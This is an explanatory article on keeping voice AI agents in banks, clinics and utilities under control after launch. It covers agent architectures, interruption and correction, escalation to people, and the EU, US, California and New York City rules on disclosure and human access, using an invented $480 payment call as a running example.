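# Stopping, correcting, escalating and auditing voice AI agents in regulated services

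## What is a voice agent, and what does control after launch mean?

A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation and can act through connected systems while it talks, for example to look up a balance, move an appointment or send a payment. Banks, insurers, clinics, utilities and public bodies use voice agents to answer and place telephone calls. Current agents generate replies using a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and often audio.

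Companies have used interactive voice response systems to automate phone calls since the 1970s, long before language models. These systems play prompts and respond to keypad tones or a limited set of spoken words. Many use VoiceXML, a markup language for spoken menus and forms. *Dialogue*, a presentation from the web standards organization W3C, describes a VoiceXML application as basically a finite state automaton, which has a fixed set of states and fixed transitions between them. A designer can therefore list every path. A menu with five options at each of four levels has 5⁴ = 625 end points, and a bank can test all of them before launch.

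A bank cannot list every conversation a caller might have with a voice agent, as it could with a phone menu. The caller can say anything, in any order, and change her mind mid-sentence, and the model composes a new reply each time. The bank can still list the actions the agent can request, such as "pay" or "freeze card". Much of the control that a menu designer exercised before launch therefore moves to after launch, when the people on a call and those responsible for it must be able to step in.

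In an invented example, a customer calls her bank, passes the identity check and asks the voice agent to pay $480 to her landlord, who is already on her list of payees. While the agent is reading the payment back, she says, "No, wait." She has not yet explained whether the amount is wrong, the payee is wrong or she no longer wants to pay.

### From the caller's voice to the bank's systems

In the older of the two main designs, the cascade, separate components handle the call. Audio arrives from the telephone line in short slices, and a voice activity detector classifies each as speech or silence. When the customer pauses after "landlord", an end-of-turn detector estimates whether she has finished speaking. Meanwhile, a speech recognizer turns the audio into text. The language model receives that text along with its instructions and the conversation so far, and generates either a reply or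 a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to another system, in this case "pay" with an amount and a payee. The bank's software carries out or refuses the request and returns the result. The model then writes a sentence about the result, and a speech synthesizer turns that sentence into audio.

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for these stages in two cascades, one built on the open-source framework Pipecat and the other on LiveKit Agents, also open source. Both used the language model gpt-4.1-mini and received the same recordings of a freight carrier haggling over a price. The recognizer delivered its final text about 0.23 seconds after the carrier stopped speaking. The language model needed about 0.69 seconds to begin a reply, and a tool call added 1.0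 to 1.1 seconds. In all, the carrier waited a median of 2.6 seconds for an answer from the Pipecat agent and 3.1 seconds from the LiveKit agent. Much of the variation in LiveKit came from the end-of-turn detector, which usually took 0.58 seconds but in 31.2% of responses classified the carrier's line as unfinished and waited for its maximum of 2.5 seconds. A caller can start talking again during any of these intervals, while the agent is already processing what she said before.

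Developers shorten the wait by overlapping the stages. According to *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, this overlap creates the impression of an instant reply, and a streaming cascade can produce its first audio in about 755 milliseconds. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes a more aggressive version, in which a tool starts running on a partial transcript while the user is still speaking. A bank that adopted this technique could fetch a balance early with little harm, but it would have to exclude payments, because the agent could send $480 before the customer had finished speaking.

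The other main design is the speech-to-speech model, which takes in and produces audio, combining the recognizer, language model and synthesizer in a single model. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime conversations* describes the sequence. Audio streams in, a voice activity detector marks where the caller starts and stops, and the model generates a spoken response with no text step in between. When the model calls a tool, the developer's code receives the function's name and arguments, runs the function, returns the output and asks the model to respond. The detector and the tools remain separate from the model.

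Some newer models also remove the detector. They are full duplex, so they can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI opened one of them, GPT-Live-1, to outside developers in September 2026 (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that audio flows in and out of the voice model continuously, while a second model in the background handles harder reasoning and tool use. In the bank call, the voice model would talk to the customer while the background model prepared the payment.

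### What each design leaves open to inspection

The designs differ in how much an operator can read, adjust or block while a call is running.

| | Cascade | Speech-to-speech, one turn at a time | Full duplex with a background model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the caller's turn | Separate detector with settings | Separate detector with settings | Inside the voice model |
| Caller's words | The text that the language model works from | A transcript made alongside the audio | A transcript made alongside the audio |
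| Reply, before the caller hears it | Text that software can check or change | Audio and its transcript | The background result, which software can check in some configurations; the voice model then paraphrases it |
| Tool call | Structured request to the operator's software | Structured request to the operator's software | Structured request to the operator's software |

The cascade's main advantage is that it produces text between its stages. OpenAI's guide *Voice agents* recommends a chained pipeline to developers who want to store the transcript, run policy checks before the text agent responds, and generate speech only after the workflow reaches an approved answer. Popoca Moran and colleagues write that the internal stages of a speech-to-speech model "cannot be observed or tuned". Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Voice Agents*, that when one model does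 everything, an observer may be unable to tell a missing decision from an incorrect one. If the customer's $480 turns into $418, a bank with a cascade can use the log to find out whether the error arose in the recognizer or in the language model. With a speech-to-speech model, the bank has the audio and the tool call but no record of the step between them.

Text that an operator can inspect may still be wrong. In the freight test, the two cascades, which are easier to inspect than GPT-Live, had low word error rates of 6.03% and 4.93%. But their error rates on sums of money, which a bank most needs to get right, were 13.01% and 12.61%, compared with 2.86% for GPT-Live. The test used one speaker, in Spanish, with default settings, so a bank should not expect the same figures.

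Transcripts from speech-to-speech models need a different caution because the model responds to the audio, and the transcript is a by-product. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference*, which covers a competing voice model, specifies that transcription is independent of the model's turn and implies no ordering between the two. With GPT-Live, both parties can also talk at once. Uberti and Malkani describe a server that uses partial transcripts and timing to infer whose turn it is to speak. It keeps a speculative view of the conversation, which can still change, and an authoritative record. Because the server infers the turns, even the authoritative record is a reconstruction of the conversation.

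Tool calls look much the same in every design. A request to make a payment reaches the bank's software as a function name with arguments, and the software can refuse it. This boundary between the agent and the software probably matters more than the choice of architecture for controlling what the agent does, as opposed to what it says.

### Five properties

Control after launch means that the agent is interruptible, correctable, escalable, constrained and auditable. Some of these properties are also legal requirements, but each has its own technical meaning.

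An agent is *interruptible* if people can halt it partway through what it is saying or doing. Callers interrupt most often, and they need the agent to stop within milliseconds. Popoca Moran and colleagues cite research on ten languages in which the most frequent gap between one speaker's turn and the next is between 0 and 200 milliseconds, so two more seconds of speech after "wait" will seem very long. Staff also need to be able to stop a single payment within seconds and the whole service within minutes. An interruptible agent need not fall silent at every sound, because listeners often produce backchannels, short sounds such as "mm-hm" that they make to show attention and not to stop the speaker.

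*Correctable* means that when somebody replaces a wrong detail, everything that follows uses the new one. If the customer says "four hundred and sixty, not four eighty", the spoken reply, the pending payment and the stored record all have to change. She makes that correction in seconds, but bank staff may have to make one days later, when she disputes an entry. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point after which an interpretation has entered stored state, a plan or an executable request. A correction before that point is an edit, but after it other components may already depend on the old detail, and somebody may have to cancel or reverse what they did with it.

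A call is *escalable* if it can pass to a person able to take it over. The caller may ask for the transfer, a software rule may trigger it, or a member of staff may step in. OpenAI supports staff intervention with a server-side connection that lets an operator monitor or control an existing session while the audio continues on its main path. The transfer takes seconds or minutes, depending on the queue, and its usefulness depends on what information the person receives with the call. A colleague who picks up the bank call needs to know that the status of a $480 payment is uncertain.

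The agent is *constrained* if limits on its words and actions hold whatever the caller says and whatever the model generates. Risk and compliance staff set the limits over days or weeks, and software applies them within milliseconds on every call. In the freight experiment, for example, the agent had to submit each price to a tool before saying it aloud, and the tool rejected anything above 21,000 pesos. The model could not reveal this ceiling under persuasion, because only the tool contained it. An instruction in the model's prompt is weaker because it works only if the model follows it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to enforce permissions and required confirmations in their own application.

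*Auditable* means that someone who was not on the call, such as a supervisor the next morning or a regulator months later, can establish what happened and on whose authority. Xu and colleagues list the questions to answer, including who spoke, whether that speaker was authorized, what action the system executed, what evidence establishes the resulting state and whether anyone can reverse it. A recording of the call is enough to answer only some of these. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* tells developers to track transcript text, played audio and the progress of background tasks separately. In the bank call, these three could easily differ. The transcript might contain a full confirmation when the customer had heard only half of it and the payment had already gone through.

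### Three meanings of "stop"

When the customer says "No, wait," she is asking for something to stop, and "stop" can mean three things here. Stopping the speech means the agent falls silent. Stopping the action means the $480 does not leave her account, or is returned to it. Stopping the service means the bank takes the agent off its telephone lines, or disables one function, such as payments, on every call.

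When a voice agent stops speaking, a payment it was making may still be going through. With GPT-Live, an interruption leaves background work running, and the bank's application must either finish it or cancel it. When a caller interrupts Gemini, Google Cloud's server by default cancels the speech and discards any pending function calls. But a canceled call may already have had side effects, which the developer's software "may attempt to undo", according to pub.dev's *LiveServerToolCallCancellation class*, a documentation page for a Gemini client library. *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (Deng, Ji, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba system in which interrupting the voice leaves the task intact, and canceling the task requires a separate command. For customer-service operations that need approval, the system prepares the change, then waits for the user's decision before committing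 it.

When a customer says "wait" during a payment, there are reasons both for keeping the payment by default and for cancelling it. The customer may go on to ask "which account is that from?" and still want to pay, or say "that's my old landlord" and want the payment cancelled.

Canceling one payment does not prevent the agent from making the same mistake on the next call, so a supervisor also needs a way to stop the service. But switching the agent off does not recall payments the bank has already sent, and it cuts off callers who are mid-conversation unless the bank has somewhere to transfer them.

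### What a smooth demonstration leaves untested

The call can sound excellent without testing any of the five properties. Suppose the bank shows it to its board. The customer interrupts, and the agent stops talking at once, then replies, "Of course, I've stopped that payment."

First, nobody has checked the account. The agent's sentence is generated speech, and it would sound the same if the $480 had left a second earlier. So the board has no evidence that the interruption stopped the payment, or that a correction would have changed the amount. OpenAI similarly advises developers of a booking assistant to listen to the confirmation and also check that the correct appointment was saved. In *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) reviewed 91 evaluations and found that only 13 checked the state of an external system or a trace of the executed actions. They also examined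 three published system reports in detail and found that none measured the state of the task after an interruption.

The prompt silence is also weak evidence, because an agent that stops at any sound would have performed just as well in front of the board. In the freight experiment, both cascades stopped at almost every backchannel under their default settings, and sometimes treated the sound as an answer. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that the agent recorded a deal because the carrier had murmured "ok" while the agent was talking in three of 15 Pipecat calls, two of 15 LiveKit calls and none of 15 GPT-Live calls. These counts are small, and the researchers did not test them statistically. But if an agent makes this mistake in one call out of five, it will get through a single demonstration without making it 80% of the time, and through three in a row about half the time.

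The other properties were not tested. The customer did not ask to speak to a person. She did not try to send $48,000 or pay from an account that was not hers, so no limit had to block a payment. No one had to work out a month later, from the logs alone, what she had authorized.

Some faults appear only under real traffic. Before GPT-Live spoke to any users, OpenAI ran it silently on a growing share of live ChatGPT voice sessions while the older system still provided the answers. Uberti and Malkani report that long sessions exposed memory problems, reconnections tested the restoring of saved state, and ordinary disconnections revealed timing errors in the shutdown procedure. Short load tests had rarely shown any of this. A customer who says "No, wait" and hangs up while her payment is pending causes this kind of disconnection.

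## What does the law require of a voice agent that takes calls?

A bank that runs a voice agent must follow rules on AI, consumer protection and telephone calls, because no single statute governs voice agents. Its duties depend on where the caller lives, who placed the call and what the agent decides. Most of the rules concern whether callers know they are talking to software and whether they can reach a person. The main rules as of 5 December 2026 are described below.

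| Status | Rule | Main duty for a voice agent |
|---|---|---|
| In force | EU AI Act, Article 50 (since 2 August 2026) | Tell callers that they are talking to AI |
| In force | EU Directive 2023/2673 (since 19 June 2026) | Offer a person to consumers who buy financial services through online tools |
| In force | US Telephone Consumer Protection Act, as the regulator interpreted it in February 2024 | Get consent before calling people with an AI voice |
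| In force | California AB 3030 (since 1 January 2025) | Identify AI-generated clinical messages and explain how to reach a person |
| Adopted, adaptation period running | Spain's Law 10/2025 (until late December 2026) | Do not make automation the only channel |
| Adopted, not yet applicable | California AB 1609 (from 1 January 2027) | Try to connect callers to a person within 15 minutes, or book an appointment |
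| Adopted, not yet applicable | EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Let trained staff oversee and stop the system |
| Proposed | New York City rule on automated customer service (20 October 2026) | Transfer callers to a person in a single step |
| Proposed | US federal rules on offshore call centers (March 2026) | Transfer callers to a representative in the United States |

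### Telling callers that they are talking to software

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has the broadest disclosure rule. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest. On the telephone, that means the opening seconds of the call. The Act makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A provider would have trouble relying on that exception if its agent had a lifelike voice and said "mm-hm" while the customer talked.

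The duty falls on the provider. This is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that buys a finished agent from a vendor is a deployer, meaning a party that uses the system, and the vendor has to build in the announcement. A bank that assembles an agent from a general-purpose voice model and runs it under its own brand is probably the provider as well. Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

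Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output so that other software can recognize it as artificial. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty applies only as far as marking is technically feasible, which limits it on telephone lines because they carry a narrow band of sound and compress it. According to the law firm Cobalt, the European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and a voluntary code of practice covers marking.

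California's AB 1609, which takes effect in January, is narrower. A large business may not represent that a customer service chatbot is human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. The disclosure must be in the same medium as the conversation, so a notice on a bank's website would not be enough for a phone call. New York City's proposal would require businesses to promptly disclose every automated system, even a traditional phone menu that nobody could mistake for a person.

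### Which agents are high-risk under EU law

The AI Act's stricter duties, including human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. A voice agent's classification depends on the decision it makes or influences during the call, because answering the telephone for a bank or a clinic is not a listed use.

In finance, the list covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud. In insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. A voice agent would therefore be high-risk if it interviewed a loan applicant and produced a credit score, or if it quoted a health insurance premium based on the caller's answers. An agent that takes a motor insurance claim would not be high-risk, because the insurance entry covers neither motor policies nor claims.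 The bank agent in the $480 example also falls outside the list, because it only carries out a payment.

Emergency lines are the clearest case. Annex III covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities among them, or triage emergency patients. It also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A clinic's agent that books routine appointments would probably fall outside Annex III, but it could be covered if it also sorted callers by the urgency of their symptoms. If its software counted as a medical device, it might also be high-risk under a separate rule for regulated products.

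The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Software that analyzes the sound of a caller's voice for anger could meet this definition. An operator that adds such software to transfer distressed callers to a person sooner could therefore bring its agent into the high-risk class. Inferring frustration from the words of the transcript probably doesn't meet the definition, because text is not biometric data.

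Under Article 6, a system used in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An agent that only collects a loan applicant's name and address might qualify. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or behavior.

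The other concerns utilities, because Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a system meant only for user assistance, service efficiency, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. A voice agent that takes meter readings should therefore fall outside the list. One that could disconnect a household's heating would be harder to classify.

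For high-risk agents, the part of the Act closest to control after launch is Article 14, which requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use.

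Article 14 gives the power to stop the system to its overseers, not to callers, although a provider may let callers interrupt it too. The Act does not define a "safe state". A machine tool is usually safe when it stands still. But if a supervisor halts a voice agent during an emergency call, silence would be dangerous, so the halt is safe only if someone else picks up the call at once. A provider of such an agent would have to work out what "safe state" means for each stage of the conversation.

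These duties are not yet binding. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products, but the amending regulation moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, the burden on companies came from late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. For now, the provider of a high-risk voice agent in the EU must design it so that callers know it is AI, but Article 14 does not yet require the provider to design it so that people can stop it.

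### The right to reach a person

EU law already gives consumers a limited right to human intervention when they buy financial services at a distance. Directive 2023/2673 added this right as Article 16d of the EU's consumer rights rules. When a trader uses online tools, a consumer can ask for and obtain human intervention before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The trader must provide it in the same language as the pre-contractual information.

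The article applies more clearly to a website that sells loans than to a telephone line. A voice agent inside a banking app seems to count as an online tool, but one that answers an ordinary phone number may not, and a national court could have to decide. The article also concerns explanations of a contract, so a customer who wants help with a payment from an account she opened years ago would have to argue that hers is a justified case.

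Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation also gives people the right, in many cases, to demand human intervention and contest a company's decision about them if it was purely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. This right could apply if a voice agent refuses a loan on its own, but not if it misunderstands an address.

Spain has gone further with Law 10/2025 on customer service, which bars large companies and providers of basic services from using automated answering as their only channel. It also sets them a target of answering 95% of calls in under three minutes on average. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt.

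**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the statute and its earlier drafts. The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and to customers whose account address is in California. The duty to offer callers a person applies whether or not the business uses AI, unlike the disclosure rule, so a company cannot avoid that duty by going back to a keypad menu.

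The law requires a business to let customers ask for a person during business hours through commonly understood commands, menu choices or speech. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. Once the customer has reached a person, the business must try to limit each hold to 15 minutes and the total time in holds, waits and escalation queues to one hour. Pharmacies subject to California's patient consultation rule can instead return a call within one business hour.

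A business meets the "good faith" standard for these numbers if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable measures that it designed to achieve compliance. Missing the deadline on one call is therefore not automatically a violation, and a prosecutor would have to look at how the business staffs and runs its lines. Only public prosecutors can bring a case. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one.

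The law exempts credit reporting agencies, and hospitals when they communicate about care, scheduling, billing or insurance. It also exempts telecommunications and water services that comply with specified rules of the state utilities commission. Public bodies are not covered because the law applies only to private businesses. No exemption names banks, insurers or electricity companies. But the law defines "services" as paid ones and excludes those with a free option and a paid upgrade, so a bank might argue that the law does not cover its dealings with customers who have free accounts.

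The statute also excuses a failure to comply caused by outages, including information technology outages, or by unforeseen circumstances. It is unclear whether these excuses cover a company that deliberately switches off a faulty voice agent, sending thousands of callers to the queue for staff. A court might not accept an outage as an excuse if the company had no plan for halting its own agent.

Suppose the bank customer asks for a person on Friday afternoon while her $480 payment is pending. Under the appointment option, the bank can comply with the law by arranging a call for Monday, even if the payment leaves her account in the meantime.

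New York City's proposal of 20 October 2026 would give callers a more direct route. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that it would apply to any company doing business in the city and cover systems in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration called it the first of its kind in the country, though California had enacted AB 1609 three weeks earlier. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which proposed the rule, claimed only that it would be a first for a city.

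According to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), the rule would require a business to disclose promptly that a system is automated. The business would also have to offer a single-step transfer to a person or, if nobody is available, instructions for getting human help. It could not advertise customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that do not address their questions, or giving them irrelevant or wrong information.

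Under the proposal, a button, a voice command or a menu choice would count as a single step. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that the caller would not have to go through more automated stages or justify the request. If the queue were unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative such as a telephone number, live chat, email or a message service with a stated response time. The proposal has no equivalent of California's 15 minutes.

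Its strength is that it puts the burden of proof on the business. If a business provided none of the specified routes to a person, the city would treat its conduct as deceptive and unconscionable unless the business proved otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones. The business would also have to keep records for three years. National Law Review adds that a separate bill before the city council, the POWER Act, might let consumers sue over violations, with statutory penalties of up to $2,500 each. For a company with millions of calls, that could cost far more than the city's fines.

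It is uncertain whether the rule would bind the bank in the running example. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that it would not cover companies under federal jurisdiction, including airlines and national banks. National Law Review says the proposal could be significant for banks, but treats it as an open question whether federal law would override the rule (preemption) for either national or state-chartered banks. Both accounts could be right if the city wrote a broad rule that federal law then narrows. Nonbank lenders and payment companies have less reason to expect to be exempt.

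Accounts of the timetable also conflict. Sundaram and National Law Review give 19 November for the public hearing, while Legal 500 gives 18 December. Infobae gives 19 November for the hearing and 18 December for the end of the comment period. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), dated 26 November, still lists the rule as a proposal.

**Offshore call centers.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, has proposed another transfer right, which would let customers of telephone, cable and satellite companies move from a foreign call center to a representative in the United States. Marashlian (2026), in *FCC Proposes Sweeping New “Call Center Onshoring” Rules*, explains that these customers could not be made to wait longer than those who reached a domestic representative directly. Only US-based representatives could handle passwords,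 bank account numbers and credit card numbers. The proposal is aimed at offshore staff, but if the final rule counted only people as representatives, a voice agent might have to hand over every call in which a customer reads out her card number. Mondaq's *Press 1 For America* reports that the FCC also asked whether it could extend the rules to businesses covered by its telemarketing rules, which would include many companies outside telecommunications.

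### Calls that the agent places, and calls about health

US law is stricter when the agent places the call. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial under the Act, even when they hold a live conversation. A company therefore needs a person's consent before its voice agent calls their mobile phone, except in an emergency. Consent to marketing calls generally has to be in writing. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, and a court can triple the amount if the violation was willful.

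The ruling carries less weight in court than it once would have. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the FCC's interpretation of the Act does not bind district courts hearing civil cases under it. A company could therefore argue that a conversational agent is not an "artificial voice". The argument looks weak, since synthetic speech fits the ordinary meaning of the words, but different courts could reach different answers.

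The Act restricts those who place calls, so a bank needs no consent under the Act to answer a customer's call with an AI voice. If the line drops and the agent calls her back, the bank does need a basis for the new call and should be able to show that she agreed to it.

California's AB 3030 sets disclosure rules for health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. In an audio conversation, the provider must tell the patient at both the start and the end that AI generated the communication. The provider must also explain how to contact a person. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message, but nobody can review a live agent's sentences before the patient hears them.

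The law excludes administrative matters such as appointments and billing, and AB 1609 also exempts hospitals' communications about both. Neither statute therefore requires a California hospital to offer callers a person if its voice agent only schedules appointments. Such an agent can still do harm, for instance by mistakenly canceling a scan that a patient has waited months for.

### The dispute over human access

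Supporters of these laws focus on what happens when automation fails. The office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), who authored AB 1609, argued that automated systems handle routine requests efficiently but struggle with cases that need judgment or flexibility, and that delays in reaching a person can affect access to medication, health care and utilities. Samuel Levine, the commissioner behind New York's proposal, told reporters that companies have used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that he expects AI to make this worse. On this view, a company that saves money when callers give up has little reason to make it easy to reach a person.

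Business groups objected first to the time limits. The original California bill required that customers reach a person within five minutes. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the limits too rigid, and a coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, objected to the ten-minute cap on total hold time and to the bill's coverage of unpaid services. Legislators gave way on much of this, raising the initial limit to fifteen minutes and the total to an hour, restricting the law to paid services and accepting an appointment as an alternative.

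The chamber still opposed a fixed time limit. It argued that staff would hurry callers off the line to reach the next person in the queue, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. Any target that measures waiting time but not results could plausibly have this effect. The appointment option should reduce the pressure, because a busy call center can book a call for the next day and let its staff finish their current calls, but this harms callers whose problems cannot wait.

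The chamber also argued that handling account issues by telephone creates security risks. A fraudster may talk a sympathetic employee into resetting a password when software would have refused. The statute partly addresses this concern because it does not require a business to open a channel that it does not already offer customers as of 1 January 2027. A bank that has a telephone line must let customers reach staff on it, but the law does not prevent staff from checking identity or refusing a risky request, so the risk depends on the bank's procedures, as it did before voice agents.

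Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised a more basic doubt about New York's proposal. According to National Law Review, he questions whether human agents will solve callers' problems if they have to follow scripts or lack the authority to act, and warns that the cost may raise prices. Consumer advocates and former regulators reply that the rule protects people from automated loops that block refunds, corrections and cancellations. That is a good reason to let callers reach a person, but it does not answer Levitin's doubt about whether that person will be able to help.

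The California statute is open to the same criticism. In a second coalition letter in June, CalChamber (2026) asked whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute rule, or only one qualified to resolve the issue. The enacted text defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support for the business, and sets no minimum authority. A bank could apparently comply by connecting the customer to someone who can see the $480 payment but cannot stop it.

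New York's proposed record-keeping duties might expose some of these failures. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary on the proposal, notes that businesses would have to count contacts from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. A high number would suggest that problems remain unsolved. But the required logs would show only whether a caller reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative, not whether anybody then corrected the charge.

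Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really resolved a problem. He fears that a vague standard will invite lawsuits. His objection is strong against the ban on unreasonable loops and unhelpful answers, because enforcing it requires someone to judge the quality of a conversation. It is much weaker against the transfer rule, which an inspector can test by calling the line and asking for a person. If the city had to drop one of the two provisions, it could drop the ban and still give callers a way to reach a person.

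### No deadline for "wait"

The older US rules for outbound calls come closest to setting a time limit on stopping. The 1991 Act directed the FCC to require automated systems to release a telephone line within five seconds of being notified that the person called has hung up. Under rules that the FCC adopted in 2012, a telemarketing call with an artificial voice must offer an automated way to opt out, and the system must end the call immediately when the person uses it. Neither provision requires an agent to pause during a call so that the person can correct it.

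For inbound calls, neither the AI Act nor California's AB 1609 specifies how quickly an agent must stop talking when a caller interrupts. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to halt high-risk systems but doesn't say how quickly they must halt. California's time limit starts when the customer asks for a person, and an agent could keep talking over her until then. New York's proposed prohibitions concern disclosure, unhelpful answers and transfers. None of these rules includes a test for whether an action has been canceled.

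Payment law has a test for whether a customer has stopped a payment in time, though legislators did not write it with voice agents in mind. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, a customer can withdraw consent to a payment until the order becomes irrevocable, which for an ordinary immediate transfer happens when her bank receives it. If she withdraws in time and the bank pays anyway, the payment is unauthorized and the bank generally has to refund it. With a voice agent, it is arguable whether the bank receives the order when the customer speaks to its agent or only when the agent's tool call reaches the payment software. If she says "No, wait" while the agent is reading the payment back, she is too late under the first interpretation but may still be in time under the second.

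## How does a caller stop the agent from talking?

A caller can interrupt the agent by speaking over it, which engineers call barge-in. No rule sets how quickly the agent must stop talking after a caller says "No, wait," so the delay depends on how its developers built it. The system has to complete several steps before the caller hears silence, and a fault in any of them can leave the agent talking.

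### From "wait" to silence

The software first removes the agent's own voice from the incoming audio. Some of that voice comes back through the caller's phone, especially on speakerphone, and without this step the agent could interrupt itself. An echo canceller keeps a copy of the outgoing audio, estimates how it will sound when it returns, and subtracts the estimate. This is hardest when both parties speak at once, as they do whenever a caller interrupts, and a canceller that subtracts too much can remove part of the caller's "wait" along with the echo.

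Next, the voice activity detector checks the remaining audio for speech, and some component decides whether that speech is an interruption. If it is, the software stops generating the reply and clears any audio it has not yet played. The caller hears silence once the audio already sent to her has finished playing.

*TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how VoiceBot, a research system, stops talking when a user interrupts. Its detector checks incoming sound in slices of 100 milliseconds. When silence turns to voice while the agent is talking, the detector signals an interruption without waiting for the speech recognizer to produce text. A coordinating program then stops speech synthesis by closing its connection to the speech generator, and deletes all unplayed audio. Finally, it resets the signal so that the next interruption will register, and reconnects to the speech generator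 for the next reply.

Deleting the unplayed audio matters because these systems usually generate speech faster than they play it. If an agent has generated ten seconds of speech and played three, the caller will still hear the other seven if the system only cancels generation. VoiceBot avoids this by having the caller's device request each piece of audio only when it is ready to play it. The rest stays on the server, where the coordinator can delete it. A bank that sends audio to a telephone provider before it is due to play also has to clear the provider's buffer.

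The budget below adds up the delay for a telephone call. The figures are invented except for the 200 milliseconds, which is how much speech Pipecat, one of the frameworks in the freight experiment, needs by default before it stops the agent from talking.

| Step | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| "Wait" travels from the caller's phone to the agent | 80 |
| The echo canceller processes it | 20 |
| The detector confirms that it is speech | 200 |
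| A classifier decides that it is an interruption | 150 |
| The software cancels the reply and clears its buffers | 20 |
| The last audio already sent travels to the phone | 80 |
| The phone plays what it has buffered | 60 |
| Total | 610 |

An agent speaking 150 words a minute would say about a word and a half in 610 milliseconds. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) recorded 154 conversations between voice actors and found that an interrupted speaker kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds, so an agent that kept to the 610-millisecond limit would stop sooner than most people do. The agent would use more than half of that time to work out what the sound was, and most of the errors arise at this step.

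### Two errors and one threshold

An agent can fail to stop when the caller wants it to, or it can stop for a cough, a passing truck or an "mm-hm." The detector typically scores each slice of sound for how likely it is to be speech, and the agent stops if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the agent ignore more coughs but also miss more quiet or hesitant interruptions. Requiring a longer stretch of speech before stopping has the same effect and also adds delay.

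Suppose that 1,000 calls to a bank contain 300 real interruptions and 2,100 other sounds that callers make while the agent is talking. The rates are invented, but the ratio of seven to one is close to that in the TurnBench recordings, which contain 7,917 backchannels and 1,151 interruptions. Callers may murmur less to a machine than people do to each other. With a low threshold for stopping, the agent misses 2% of the interruptions and stops for 60% of the other sounds, so it ignores 6 interruptions and stops needlessly 1,260 times. Fewer than one in five of its stops are for real interruptions. With a high threshold, it misses 20% and stops for 10%, so it ignores 60 interruptions and stops needlessly 210 times.

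Moving from the low threshold to the high one avoids 1,050 needless stops but makes the agent ignore 54 more interruptions. The low threshold is therefore better if ignoring an interruption does more than about 19 times as much harm as stopping needlessly. That seems plausible while the agent is reading back a $480 payment but not while it is listing branch opening hours, so a bank could reasonably use different thresholds for the two.

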